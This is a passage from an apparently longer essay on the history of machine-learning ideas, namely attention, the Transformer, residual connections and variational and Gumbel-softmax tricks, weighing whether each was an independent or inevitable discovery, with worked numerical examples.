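A year later, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, addressed a weakness of the first neural translation systems. In these systems, one recurrent network, the encoder, compressed the source sentence into a fixed-length list of numbers, and a second, the decoder, wrote the translation from that list. Quality fell rapidly as sentences grew longer, and they suspected that the fixed-length list was a bottleneck. They kept one list for every source word and let the decoder take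 a weighted average of these lists before it wrote each word. The weights come from the softmax formula above, but a small trained network, rather than a dot product, calculates the scores.

BLEU scores a translation from 0 to 100 by the short word sequences it shares with a human one. With both designs trained on English–French sentences of up to 50 words, attention raised the score from 17.82 to 26.75. An attention model trained only on sentences of up to 30 words still scored 21.50. The older design got much worse on long sentences, while the 50-word attention model showed no decline even at 50 words or more. In a test sentence about a doctor's right to admit patients, based on his status as a hospital worker, the older model mistakenly based the right on his state of health, while the attention model translated the whole sentence correctly. With longer training, the 50-word attention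 model reached 28.45, still below the 33.30 of Moses, a conventional system that also used 418 million words of extra text. On sentences without rare words, the attention model scored slightly higher than Moses, 36.15 to 35.63.

*Memory Networks* (Weston, Chopra and Bordes, 15 October 2014) described a question-answering system built at Facebook. The system reads a short story in which, for example, Joe picks up the milk, goes to the office and leaves it there, and then answers where the milk is. It stores each sentence, scores them all against the question and picks the best match, then uses that sentence to help pick a second. On the hardest set of questions, it was wrong 0.6 percent of the time, compared with 83 percent for a recurrent network. But its training data marked the sentences that contained the answer, an advantage the recurrent network lacked.

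The original Memory Networks model needed the relevant sentences marked during training because it picked one sentence outright, which blocks the error signal just as Rosenblatt's and Widrow's step units did. *End-To-End Memory Networks* (Sukhbaatar et al., 2015) replaced this choice with a weighted average. According to *Working Memory Networks* (2018), this change removed the need for the marked sentences.

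The fourth paper, *Neural Turing Machines* (2014), came from Graves, Wayne and Danihelka at DeepMind. It describes a network with a separate memory that it can read and write, designed to learn simple procedures, such as copying and sorting, from examples. To read, the network compares a key with the contents of every memory slot, applies softmax to the similarities and takes the weighted average of the slots. It can also shift its weights to neighbouring slots, which helps with tasks where position matters more than content. Graves, Wayne and Danihelka made reading and writing "blurry" so that gradient descent could train the whole system.

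### How many discoveries there were

In slides for a talk on Memory Networks, Weston, Chopra and Bordes (2015) noted that the Neural Turing Machine had appeared five days after their system. The blogger acolyer (2016), in *Memory Networks Weston et al. 2015*, thought that the two projects had developed independently and wondered whether this was "an idea whose time has come". Five days is too short for one group to have copied the other. But the idea they shared was a network with a large separate memory, and only one of them used the weighted average.

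The four papers are therefore not four independent discoveries of attention. Graves worked on two of them, and the later one names both his handwriting model and the translation paper as precursors. The first version of *Memory Networks* already cites the translation paper, describing it as a special case in which the memory holds a single sentence, but only a later revision mentions the handwriting model. Bahdanau and colleagues discuss Graves's handwriting model as a similar approach, but explain that it would not suit translation because its window only moves forward and can't handle languages that put words in a different order.

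Bahdanau gave his account in an email that Andrej Karpathy published in December 2024. He was an intern in Bengio's laboratory in Montreal and doubted that a whole sentence would fit into one vector. His first idea was a pair of cursors, one moving through each sentence. Cho recognized this as equivalent to Graves's transducer, and it would have taken too long to build in the five weeks that remained. Bahdanau then thought of letting the decoder learn where to look, as his own eyes had moved back and forth in translation exercises at school. He wrote that he may have read the handwriting paper by then. He saw the Neural Turing Machine about six weeks after his own paper came out, and recognized the same idea, developed for a different reason. Cho recalled in SuperDataScience's *Attention, World Models and the Future of AI, with Prof. Kyunghyun Cho* that Bahdanau came in one morning and worked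 through the idea on paper, and that Cho immediately sensed it would work.

Content-based attention is most defensibly counted as a doublet, with papers from the Montreal group and Graves's group about seven weeks apart. Even that is uncertain. Work on a paper as elaborate as *Neural Turing Machines* was probably well under way before September 2014, but Graves's group could have changed how the memory works after reading the translation paper. Both groups also had access to Graves's soft window, and it is a fairly short step from weighting letters by position to weighting words by content.

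### Whether attention came on time

Bahdanau takes something close to the input view. He wrote that attention was a nearly obvious idea that had to wait until graphics processors were fast enough for people to take deep learning seriously, and that others would soon have found it. His account is some evidence for this view, since an inventor has little reason to understate his own part. But he wrote it ten years later, when everybody in the field used attention and it was hard to remember not knowing about it.

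The dates mostly support his account. Neural translation of this kind was so new in 2014 that Bahdanau and colleagues describe the whole family of methods as proposed that year. The study showing that quality fell with sentence length also dates from 2014, so the problem and its solution appeared months apart.

"Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate" cites a much earlier attempt at neural translation, by Forcada and Ñeco in 1997, so somebody could have run into the bottleneck then. But limited compute would have made a convincing demonstration difficult. The 50-word attention model trained for 111 hours on one graphics card. If the card sustained four trillion operations a second, that is about 1.6 × 10¹⁸ operations. A late-1990s workstation doing a hundred million operations a second would have needed some 500 years, or 50 if the card ran at a tenth of the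 assumed speed. A toy version would have been feasible, as it was for backpropagation in the 1960s, but less likely to impress anyone, since the advantage of attention grows with the length of the sentence.

### The fast weights of 1991

Schmidhuber dates the idea much earlier. In a June 2026 essay, summarized in akmaier's *Five Months in Munich*, he claims that his technical report of 26 March 1991 contains the first kind of Transformer. The report describes two networks, one slow and one fast. The slow network has ordinary weights, which stay fixed after training. As each item of input arrives, it computes changes to the fast network's weights, which serve as a short-term memory. In one version, the slow network produces two lists of numbers for each item, multiplies every number in one list by every number in the other, and adds the resulting table, called the outer product, to the fast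 weights.

Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, proved that attention without softmax is the same calculation. If the scores themselves serve as weights, then

output = Σⱼ *v*ⱼ(*k*ⱼ · *q*) = (Σⱼ *v*ⱼ ⊗ *k*ⱼ) *q* = *Wq*,

where ⊗ is the outer product and *W* is the table of fast weights. The three-word example shows both routes. Multiplying the scores by the values gives 1 × 5 + 0 × 2 + 3 × 10 = 35. The fast-weight network instead stores 5 × (1, 0) + 2 × (2, −1) + 10 × (1, 1) = (19, 8), then multiplies by the query (1, 2), and gets 19 + 16 = 35.

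Schmidhuber has a personal stake in this result, but anyone can check the algebra. Jimmy Ba, Geoffrey Hinton and others also published the equivalence in 2016, as *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) acknowledges.

The equivalence leaves out the softmax, though, so the output need not be an average of the values. In the example it is 35, which is larger than any of the three. The table *W* also stays the same size however many words go into it, and Schlag and colleagues point out that it can hold only as many separate associations as a key has numbers. The example has three words but only two numbers in each key, so looking up "the" with its own key, (1, 0), returns 19 instead of 5. Attention with softmax keeps every key and value, which lets the network pick out a single word from a long passage. This takes more memory, and the number of operations grows with the square of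 the text's length. The 1991 design also had no separate query, and the fast network used the input itself instead.

Whether attention dates from 1991 or 2014 depends on how it is defined. Schmidhuber had it in 1991 if it means learning to store pairs and retrieve them by matching, but not if it means a normalized average over items that all remain available. Fixed rules for storing pairs as outer products go back at least to 1961, but his network was new in learning what to store. The groups of 2013 and 2014 do not seem to have started from his work. Weston and colleagues mention it in their revised paper as something that "can potentially be used as memory", which suggests they had not built on it.

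The broader description is harder to reconcile with the input view, because it puts the discovery more than twenty years before attention became useful and means the 2014 groups rediscovered it. By Schmidhuber's own account, compute was millions of times more expensive in 1991. That may explain why nobody did much with fast weights in the meantime, but he had the idea despite the expense.

### One Transformer

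By 2016 attention was a standard addition to recurrent networks. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) removed the recurrent network and kept the attention. Its Transformer computes a query for each word and compares it with all the words in the same sentence, an operation called self-attention. Layers of self-attention alternate with ordinary layers that process each word separately.

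Self-attention's main advantage is that the computer can process all the words at once. A recurrent network needs 40 steps for a 40-word sentence, and each step depends on the result of the one before, so much of a graphics processor sits idle. Self-attention compares every pair of words, which takes on the order of *n*²*d* operations per layer for *n* words and lists of *d* numbers. A recurrent layer takes on the order of *nd*². With 40 words and lists of 512 numbers, that is about 0.8 million operations for self-attention and 10.5 million for the recurrent layer. Self-attention also lets two distant words affect each other in one step, while a recurrent network has to carry the information through all the words between them.

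The Transformer needed several other ideas to work. Dot products of long vectors become so large that softmax gives nearly all the weight to one word and the gradients almost vanish, so "Attention Is All You Need" divided each score by the square root of the key's length. Averaging blurs information, so the paper used eight smaller attention operations, called heads, in parallel. Attention alone ignores word order, so the paper also added a code for each position.

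A note in the paper records who did what. Jakob Uszkoreit proposed replacing recurrent networks with self-attention. Ashish Vaswani and Illia Polosukhin built the first Transformer models. Noam Shazeer proposed scaled dot-product attention, multi-head attention and the position encoding. According to *Transformers the Google scientists who pioneered an AI revolution*, a newspaper account, Shazeer joined the project because he happened to overhear Uszkoreit and Vaswani talking in a hallway.

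This is the sort of accident that the individual view predicts. It is less clear how much depended on it, because Uszkoreit and Vaswani were already pursuing the idea. In the paper's tests, a version with one head scored 0.9 BLEU below the best setting. Even with that loss, the Transformer would have beaten the best single convolutional model on English–German. So without Shazeer, the team might have published a somewhat weaker Transformer. It might also have got discouraging early results and moved on, and the finished paper can't rule that out.

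### Who else was close

The Transformer uses residual connections, which date from late 2015, and layer normalization, which dates from 2016. Compute was not the constraint, since the smaller Transformer took 3.3 × 10¹⁸ operations to train, only about twice the estimate above for the Montreal model of 2014. If both components were indispensable, the Transformer became feasible some time in 2016 and was discovered within about a year. If a cruder version would have worked without them, the interval was closer to three years.

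Several groups already had some parts of the Transformer. In 2016 Jianpeng Cheng and colleagues used attention within a single sentence, which they called intra-attention, but inside a recurrent network. The same year Ankur Parikh and colleagues at Google published decomposable attention, which predicted whether one sentence follows from another without a recurrent network, but did not generate text. Uszkoreit co-wrote that paper, so it was an earlier stage of the same line of work rather than an independent rival.

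The nearest outside competitors, DeepMind's ByteNet and Facebook's ConvS2S, used convolution, in which each layer combines a word with its close neighbours, so distant words interact only after many layers. ConvS2S was published in May 2017, a month before the Transformer. It already processed all the words of a sentence at once, had position codes, and used attention between the source sentence and the translation. The only step left was to replace the convolutions with self-attention, though the history of backpropagation suggests that such a step may have been harder than it looks in hindsight.

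No other group seems to have published the full combination independently, which makes the Transformer a singleton. Ogburn's point about singletons applies here, because from June 2017 anyone at Facebook or DeepMind who was working towards it could use Google's version. Without Google's paper, a delay of a year or two seems more plausible than a decade, given how many capable people were trying to get rid of recurrence, but there is no second discoverer to confirm this judgment.

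### Substitutes

A forecaster may not need the Transformer to have been inevitable, because a different design might have served the same purpose. If a good substitute existed, losing the Transformer would have delayed language models by less than the time it took somebody else to find the Transformer. Whether one existed matters a good deal here because the move to the Transformer accounts for a large share of measured algorithmic progress.

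Vaswani and colleagues compared their design with the convolutional ones on English–German translation:

| Model | BLEU | Operations in training |
|---|---|---|
| ByteNet | 23.75 | not reported |
| ConvS2S | 25.16 | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ |
| ConvS2S, several models combined | 26.36 | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ |
| Transformer, smaller version | 27.3 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Transformer, larger version | 28.4 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

ConvS2S used about three times as much compute as the smaller Transformer and scored two points lower. If developers' training compute grows fourfold a year, they make up a threefold disadvantage in about ten months. A combination of several ConvS2S models used 23 times as much compute as the smaller Transformer and still scored lower, although combining models is an inefficient use of compute and a larger single network might have done better. So matching the Transformer's quality would probably take more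 than ten months of compute growth, even in translation.

The figure could be much higher for today's language models. In ConvS2S, the number of operations needed to connect two words grows in proportion to the distance between them. This is tolerable in a sentence but a serious handicap in a book. However, researchers would have kept improving convolutional and recurrent networks if nothing better had come along, and most had little reason to after 2017. Linear Transformers, which Schlag and colleagues traced back to fast weights, use a memory of constant size and are another possible substitute. But researchers developed them by modifying the Transformer, so they are poor evidence of what the field would have built without it.

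## Residual connections: Highway Networks, ResNet and their forerunners

The Transformer relies on residual connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output. Networks with many layers train badly without something of this kind. Five papers presented versions of the idea between May and December 2015. The last, from a Microsoft team in Beijing, became the standard version. The team described the first as concurrent work, although it had been public for seven months.

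### Why deep networks failed to train

As an error signal passes back through a network, each layer multiplies it by some factor. In a chain with one unit per layer, the factor is *w* · *f*′(*s*), the weight times the slope of the unit's function, and the gradient at the bottom contains the product of all the factors above it. If every factor is 0.9, ten layers leave 35 percent of the signal, but a hundred leave only about 0.003 percent. If every factor is 1.1, the signal grows almost 14,000-fold over a hundred layers. The S-shaped function that made backpropagation possible is especially prone to shrinking the signal because its slope never exceeds 0.25. With weights of 1, a hundred layers leave at most 0.25¹⁰⁰ of the signal, or about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹. Sepp Hochreiter, a student of Schmidhuber's, analysed these vanishing and exploding gradients in his 1991 diploma thesis.

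By early 2015 researchers had partial remedies that let networks with tens of layers start learning. They chose starting weights that kept signals about the same size from layer to layer, and they used batch normalization, which rescales the numbers inside a network during training.

But *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) found that extra layers could still reduce accuracy. A 34-layer network classified images less accurately than an 18-layer one, even on the images it had trained on, so overfitting could not be the reason. Training three times as long did not help. The gradients also did not become very small, which made vanishing gradients an unlikely cause.

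A 34-layer network can always match an 18-layer one by using the same 18 layers and letting the other 16 pass their input on unchanged. It was therefore odd that the deeper network had a higher training error. Kaiming He and colleagues suspected that gradient descent has trouble getting several nonlinear layers to copy their input.

### What adding the input back does

Their remedy was to make copying the default. A residual block computes

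*y* = *x* + *F*(*x*),

where *F* usually consists of two or three ordinary layers. If the best thing a block can do is copy its input, training only has to push the weights in *F* towards zero. Otherwise *F* learns the difference between the input and the desired output, which is the "residual" of the name.

The slope of such a block is 1 + *F*′(*x*). Suppose that *F* has a slope of 0.01. A hundred plain layers with that slope would shrink the error signal to 10⁻²⁰⁰ of its size, whereas a hundred residual blocks multiply it by 1.01¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7. In a follow-up, He, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, worked this out for a stack of *N* blocks. The output of the stack is the original input plus everything the blocks have added,

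*x*_N = *x*₀ + Σ *F*(*x*ᵢ),

so the gradient at the bottom is

∂*L*/∂*x*₀ = ∂*L*/∂*x*_N · (1 + ∂/∂*x*₀ Σ *F*(*x*ᵢ)).

Because of the 1, the error signal travels from the top of the stack to the bottom without passing through any weights, but it can still shrink or explode. If every *F* had a slope of −0.1, each block's factor would be 0.9 again, and with slopes of +0.1 the signal would explode. The method works because the blocks tend to make small changes, and the 2015 paper's measurements of layer outputs support this.

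The formula is exact only if nothing else acts on the sum. The 2015 design set negative numbers to zero after every addition, which interfered slightly with the shortcut. The 2016 paper moved this step inside *F*, and a 1,001-layer network then reached an error rate of 4.62 percent on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes.

### The gated version

Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber (2015), in *Highway Networks*, had started from a different place. They worked in Lugano, in the group that had developed long short-term memory (LSTM), a type of recurrent network from the 1990s. An LSTM keeps information in a memory cell *c*, and in the 1997 version each time step adds something to the cell's old contents:

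*c*ₜ = *c*ₜ₋₁ + *i*ₜ*g*ₜ.

Here *g*ₜ is the new content and *i*ₜ is a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that controls how much of it to store. The old contents carry over with a factor of exactly 1, so the error signal can survive many time steps. Srivastava and colleagues applied the same principle to layers instead of time steps. Their general formula is

*y* = *T*(*x*) · *H*(*x*) + *C*(*x*) · *x*,

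where *H* is an ordinary layer, the gate *T* sets how much of its output to use, and the gate *C* sets how much of the input to carry forward. The network computes both gates afresh for every input.

In their experiments, they simplified this by setting *C* = 1 − *T*, which makes the output a weighted average of *H*(*x*) and *x*. They also gave *T* a negative starting bias, so the network mostly copies its input at the start of training. With a bias of −3, for example, *T* starts at about 0.05, and a unit with an input of 2 and an *H*(*x*) of 5 outputs 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 2 = 2.15.

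With both gates fully open (*T* = *C* = 1), the general formula becomes *y* = *H*(*x*) + *x*, which is ResNet's. The simplified version does not allow this, because one gate closes as the other opens. Its closest setting is 0.5 for both gates, which halves the shortcut at every block. In a 110-layer ResNet, which has 54 blocks, a signal that travels only through the shortcuts would be multiplied by 0.5⁵⁴, or about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷. When He and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10, the error rose from 6.61 to 12.35 percent. ResNet is therefore a special case of the general formula that Srivastava and colleagues published, but the networks they trained used the simplified version.

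Those networks solved the training problem. On handwritten digits, plain networks got much worse between 10 and 100 layers, while Highway Networks got only slightly worse. In the longer version of the paper, *Training Very Deep Networks* (2015), the 100-layer Highway Network had a training loss more than a hundred times lower than a plain network of similar size. It was less clear whether the extra layers helped. On CIFAR-10, a 19-layer Highway Network had an error of 7.54 percent and a 32-layer one had 8.80 percent, although the deeper network had only about half as many weights.

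### What ResNet demonstrated

Kaiming He and colleagues showed that making networks deeper could improve their accuracy. Their main test was ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. They trained the same networks with and without shortcuts, which added no weights in this comparison. The table gives the percentage of test images for which the network's first guess was wrong.

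| Data | Layers | Plain network | With shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 18 | 27.94 | 27.88 |
| ImageNet | 34 | 28.54 | 25.03 |
| CIFAR-10 | 110 | over 60 | 6.43 (best of five runs) |

In 18-layer networks, the shortcuts sped up training but barely changed the final error. Without shortcuts, a 34-layer network did worse than an 18-layer one; with them it did better, and deeper networks improved further. The ImageNet competition counted an answer as wrong only if the right class was missing from the network's top five guesses. By this measure, single networks of 50, 101 and 152 layers had errors of 5.25, 4.60 and 4.49 percent. A combination of six networks reached 3.57 percent and won the 2015 competition. In *Deep Residual Learning*, their slides on the competition, He and colleagues compared this with 16.4 percent for an 8-layer entry in 2012 and 6.7 percent for a 22-layer entry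 in 2014.

Adding layers eventually stopped helping. A 1,202-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 without difficulty, but its test error of 7.93 percent was worse than the 110-layer network's, probably because the larger network was too big for such a small dataset.

### The papers in between

Three other papers appeared between *Highway Networks* and ResNet. All of them added gated connections between the layers of an LSTM.

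In July, Kalchbrenner, Danihelka and Graves (2015) published *Grid Long Short-Term Memory*, which put memory cells along the depth of a network as well as along time. An 18-layer network of this kind learned to add 15-digit numbers with over 99 percent accuracy, while ordinary stacked LSTMs reached at most 51 percent. All three worked at DeepMind, and Graves had earlier published with Schmidhuber. They cite *Highway Networks* as related work but don't say whether they had the idea before reading that paper.

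Yao, Cohn and colleagues (2015) write in *Depth-Gated LSTM* that they developed their method independently and learned of the earlier work later. They had presented the method at a summer workshop on 14 August, and they thank Schmidhuber for pointing out the earlier work. In October, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2015) also reported, in *Highway Long Short-Term Memory RNNs for Distant Speech Recognition*, that they had noticed similar work only after developing their own. Going from three layers to eight raised the word error rate of their ordinary LSTM from 50.7 to 52.6 percent, but raised that of their gated LSTM only from 50.4 to 50.7 percent.

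These last two papers should count as one discovery, because they use the same formula for the gate, came out of the same workshop, and share an author, Kaisheng Yao of Microsoft Research. That leaves a fairly well-documented doublet, with one discovery from Lugano in May and the other from the workshop in August. Since an LSTM already contains a gated path through time, anyone who stacked LSTMs and had trouble with depth was close to the idea. The LSTM therefore explains much of the coincidence, as Graves's soft window may explain the one in attention.

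### How independent ResNet was

Kaiming He and colleagues write that Highway Networks are "concurrent with our work". By December 2015 they knew the Highway papers well. They cite them as evidence that deep plain networks train badly, compare their own CIFAR-10 results with those of Highway Networks, and report the spread of their runs in the same format. Nobody outside the team can tell whether they had the idea for the shortcut before they read about it.

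Some evidence suggests that the ResNet team might have arrived at the idea independently. For the observation that more layers can increase the training error, they also cite an earlier paper by two members of the team, He and Sun. It appeared at a conference in June 2015, so He and Sun had probably met the problem on their own and written the paper before *Highway Networks* came out in May. The team's reasoning also differs from that of *Highway Networks*. They argue that added layers could simply copy their input, but that training fails to find this solution, and they compare their method with techniques in image retrieval and numerical computing that also work with differences. None of this resembles a memory cell. As with Rumelhart's roundabout path to backpropagation, the different reasoning makes an independent origin more credible. However, Rumelhart was recounting how he reached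 the idea, whereas a research paper gives the best argument for a method, which may not be how its authors found it.

Preparing the competition entry must also have taken much of the seven months. But in machine learning, seven months is long enough to read a preprint, remove its gates and run large experiments. The two projects overlapped, so "concurrent" is a fair description, but it doesn't establish that they were independent.

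The two groups drew on each other's work. In February 2015 He and three colleagues had published a better way to choose starting weights, and Srivastava and colleagues used it for the plain networks in their comparison. Both groups were reading the same literature and facing the same obstacle.

Without the Microsoft team, the field would still have had a way to train 100-layer networks, but it is less clear that somebody would soon have dropped the gates. Srivastava and colleagues were unlikely to do so. They had considered fixed shortcuts and saw the gates as an advantage, because a gate can respond differently to different inputs. But removing the gates was easy to try, and many people wanted deeper image classifiers, so a delay of a year or so seems more likely than a long one.

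### The dispute over credit

Schmidhuber responded soon after the competition with a note titled *Microsoft Wins ImageNet 2015 through Feedforward LSTM without Gates*. He congratulated the winners and said he liked the ResNet paper a lot, but objected that it discussed vanishing gradients without mentioning Hochreiter. The ResNet paper does cite the 1997 LSTM paper, as the source of the gates in Highway Networks.

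Schmidhuber (2025) made the case at length a decade later in *Who invented deep residual learning?*, noting that the ResNet paper had become the most cited scientific article of the century. His timeline begins with Hochreiter's 1991 thesis, which proposed recurrent connections with a fixed weight of 1. It continues with the 1997 LSTM, the 1999 version that added a gate on the cell's old contents, and Highway Networks in May 2015. It ends with ResNet, which he describes as a Highway Network with open gates or, equivalently, a 1997 LSTM unrolled into layers.

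The algebra supports him, but one can reply that a simpler form and a decisive demonstration are contributions in their own right. Fleuret, in the course slides *Residual networks*, describes ResNet as a simplification of the idea behind Highway Networks, which seems a fair summary. The simplification removed the weights that compute the gates and a setting that needed tuning.

Researchers disagree about whether removing the gates also made the networks better. In their 2016 follow-up, He and colleagues put Highway-style gates into the 110-layer ResNet and tried a range of starting biases. Biases from 0 to −5 failed, and the best, −6, gave an error of 8.70 percent, compared with 6.61 percent without gates. They concluded that anything that shrinks the signal on the shortcut makes training harder. Srivastava, writing on GitHub as flukeskywalker, argues in *Weighted Skip Connections are Not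 Harmful for Deep Nets* that mistakes in the design of the experiment led to a wrong conclusion, and he provides code for a new comparison. If he is right, the gates were unnecessary rather than harmful, and the simpler design still has the advantage.

### Older shortcuts

Connections that skip layers are much older than Highway Networks and ResNet. Rosenblatt's 1962 book on perceptrons, in which he also came close to backpropagation, contains a diagram of a network with such connections. But he had no working method for training several layers, so he could not have intended them to help gradients pass through the network.

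Kevin Lang and Michael Witbrock had that method, and in 1988 they used shortcuts to train a network to tell two interlocking spirals apart. The network had three hidden layers of five units and 138 adjustable weights, and every layer fed all the later ones. The shortcuts made it easier for signals to reach every part of the network, a purpose close to that of the 2015 shortcuts. But each one had its own trainable weights, so the network added *Wx* instead of *x*, and nothing kept the factor on the direct path at 1. In 2016 He and colleagues tested trainable shortcuts in their 110-layer network, and the error rose to 12.22 percent.

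Statistics textbooks of the 1990s describe a direct linear connection from a network's input to its output, and Graves's 2013 handwriting network had skip connections. Kaiming He and colleagues cite the textbooks, and Srivastava and colleagues cite Graves. The closest forerunner, though, is the LSTM's memory cell, which multiplies its previous state by 1 and adds new input to it. Its inventors designed it this way to keep the gradient from vanishing.

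Residual connections therefore date to 1962, 1988, the 1990s or 2015, depending on the definition. The date is 1962 if any connection that skips a layer counts, and 2015 if the definition requires an unweighted sum repeated through a deep feedforward network.

### Why 2015

If the essential formula was available in 1997, somebody could have applied it across layers instead of time steps soon afterwards. Computers were fast enough for a small trial. The 100-layer Highway Network for handwritten digits had about 500,000 weights. At six operations per weight for each of 60,000 images, a hundred passes through the data take about 1.8 × 10¹³ operations. A late-1990s workstation doing a hundred million operations a second could have finished in about two days.

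But such a trial would have impressed nobody, because recognizing digits doesn't require a very deep network. The 100-layer Highway Network did about as well on them as a plain network with 10 layers. When Srivastava and colleagues switched off the layers of a 50-layer network one at a time, about 60 percent of them contributed almost nothing. On CIFAR-100, a harder set of pictures with 100 classes, removing any of the first 40 or so layers noticeably hurt performance.

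Researchers needed a large dataset and fast hardware to show that depth was useful. ResNet's 152-layer network used 11.3 billion multiplications and additions per image, fewer than the 19-layer network that had done well in the 2014 competition. Training it for the full 600,000 steps of 256 images still took roughly 10¹⁹ operations. The workstation would have needed over 3,000 years to do this. A graphics card sustaining four trillion operations a second, the speed assumed earlier for the 2014 translation model, would have needed about a month.

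The 34-layer network needed only a third as much computation, so a well-equipped laboratory could probably have trained it in 2012 or 2013. Batch normalization did not exist yet, but Highway Networks did not depend on it. But the best image classifiers then had eight layers, and people could still improve them by adding a few more. Better starting weights and batch normalization helped networks reach about 20 layers in 2014 and 30 in early 2015. Depth itself became the obstacle only at that point, and two remedies appeared within the year.

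The history of residual connections fits the input view better than the history of backpropagation does. Once graphics processors, ImageNet and the earlier fixes had exposed the problem, groups in several places solved it within months, at most two or three years after a solution became feasible. But the groups of 2015 were fast partly because Hochreiter and Schmidhuber had already worked out the essential step for a different kind of network, the LSTM, in the 1990s, when few others were interested.

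## Generative models: three ideas each published by two or three groups within weeks

A generative model learns from examples to produce new ones, such as photographs of people who do not exist. Between 2013 and 2022, researchers in this field published three ideas in two or three versions each, with the versions of each idea appearing within a month of one another. That left much less room for one team to learn from another than the seven months between Highway Networks and ResNet.

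| Idea | Date posted | Where the researchers worked |
|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | 20 December 2013 | University of Amsterdam |
| | 16 January 2014 | DeepMind |
| Smooth random choices | 2 November 2016 | DeepMind, Oxford |
| | 3 November 2016 | Google Brain, Cambridge, Stanford |
| Flow matching | 7 September 2022 | University of Texas at Austin |
| | 30 September 2022 | New York University |
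| | 6 October 2022 | Meta AI, Weizmann Institute |

### Sending a gradient through a random number

A variational autoencoder consists of two neural networks. The encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, the code, and the decoder tries to rebuild the image from it. For each number in the code, the encoder supplies a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the program draws the actual number *z* at random from the bell curve they define. The loss for one image is

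*L* = reconstruction error + ½ Σ (μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²),

where the sum runs over the numbers in the code. Each term of the sum is zero when μ is 0 and σ is 1, and positive otherwise, so training pulls all the codes towards one standard bell curve. Afterwards anyone can draw a code from that curve, run the decoder on it and get a new image.

The random draw gets in the way of training. Backpropagation needs to know how much *z* would change if μ or σ rose slightly, and a number that simply comes out of a random-number generator has no such slope. The reparameterization trick solves this by separating the randomness from the network. The program first draws noise ε from the standard bell curve, which does not depend on any weights, and then computes

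*z* = μ + σε.

The result has the same distribution as before, but *z* is now an ordinary sum.

Suppose that μ is 2, σ is 0.5 and the noise is 1.2. Then *z* is 2 + 0.5 × 1.2 = 2.6. If the loss is *z*², its slope with respect to *z* is 2 × 2.6 = 5.2. A small rise in μ raises *z* by the same amount, so the slope for μ is also 5.2. A small rise in σ raises *z* by 1.2 times as much, so the slope for σ is 6.24. With noise of −1.2 instead, *z* is 1.4 and the two slopes are 2.8 and −3.36. The slopes from any single draw are off, but over many draws they average 4 and 1, which are the slopes of the average loss, μ² + σ².

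An older method, the score-function estimator, also gives the correct slope on average. It multiplies the loss by the slope of the log-probability of the draw. In the example, its estimates of the slope for μ are 16.2 from the first draw and −4.7 from the second, so it would need many more draws for the average to settle near 4.

### Amsterdam and London

Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, presented the reparameterization trick as a general method for any distribution that can be written as a smooth function of noise from a fixed distribution, and they listed more than a dozen examples. Rezende, Mohamed and Wierstra (2014), in *Stochastic Backpropagation and Approximate Inference in Deep Generative Models*, started from two theorems about the gradients of averages over Gaussian distributions, which Robert Price published in 1958 and Georges Bonnet in 1964. The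 general rule they derived from these required computation that grew with the cube of the number of random variables, so they used the substitution μ + σε, with a matrix in place of σ, to reduce the computation. Their models also had several layers of random variables, while Kingma and Welling's had one.

Kingma and Welling write in a revised version of their paper that the London group worked independently, and Rezende and colleagues describe the two approaches as simultaneous and complementary. Kingma, Welling, Rezende and Mohamed published a paper together later in 2014, so relations were evidently good. The claim of independence is credible because the London paper has its own derivation and experiments on five datasets, and the two papers appeared only 27 days apart.

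At least one other pair discovered the trick. Michalis Titsias and Miguel Lázaro-Gredilla introduced it at the same 2014 conference where the London group presented its paper, and a later paper from DeepMind and Oxford counts all three introductions as independent. Others had come close. Rezende and colleagues note that Manfred Opper and Cédric Archambeau used the same identities in 2009, and that Alex Graves applied them to neural networks in 2011. Kingma and Welling cite a similar trick that Tim Salimans and David Knowles published in 2013.

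The encoder also had a precedent in the wake-sleep algorithm of 1995, which trained an encoder and a decoder together but used separate objectives that did not combine into a single loss. Work in 2012 and 2013 on stochastic variational inference probably brought the next step within reach. This method fits models with hidden variables to large datasets a small batch at a time. Noisy gradients were an obvious remaining obstacle, and several groups were publishing ways to reduce the noise.

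The title pages list no common institution, but the Amsterdam paper cites a related model published in October 2013 by Karol Gregor, Andriy Mnih and Daan Wierstra. Wierstra was also one of the three London discoverers. The groups were reading the same literature, including some of each other's work.

### Choosing from a list

The trick requires *z* to change smoothly, so it fails when the program has to pick one item from a list, such as a digit or a word. The error signal can't pass back through that kind of choice, which was also a problem in the original Memory Networks.

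Statisticians had long known the Gumbel-Max trick, which separates the noise from a random choice. The trick assigns each option *k* a positive number α*ₖ* proportional to its probability. For each option, it draws a random number *u* between 0 and 1 and adds the noise *g* = −log(−log *u*) to log α*ₖ*. It then chooses the option with the largest total, which selects each option with exactly the right probability. But taking the largest is a step function, so its slope is zero almost everywhere.

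The new idea was to replace this last step with the softmax function familiar from attention:

*x*ₖ = exp((log α*ₖ* + *g*ₖ)/τ) / Σᵢ exp((log αᵢ + *g*ᵢ)/τ).

The temperature τ controls how close the resulting shares come to a clear choice. If three options have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the draws of *u* are 0.3, 0.8 and 0.5, the totals are −0.88, 0.30 and −1.24, so the second option wins.

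| Temperature | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.324 | 0.364 | 0.312 |
| 1 | 0.203 | 0.656 | 0.141 |
| 0.5 | 0.084 | 0.876 | 0.040 |
| 0.1 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |

At a low temperature, the shares are close to a real choice, but the gradients vary greatly from draw to draw. Raising the temperature steadies the gradients, but the network then trains on blends of options that never occur in use.

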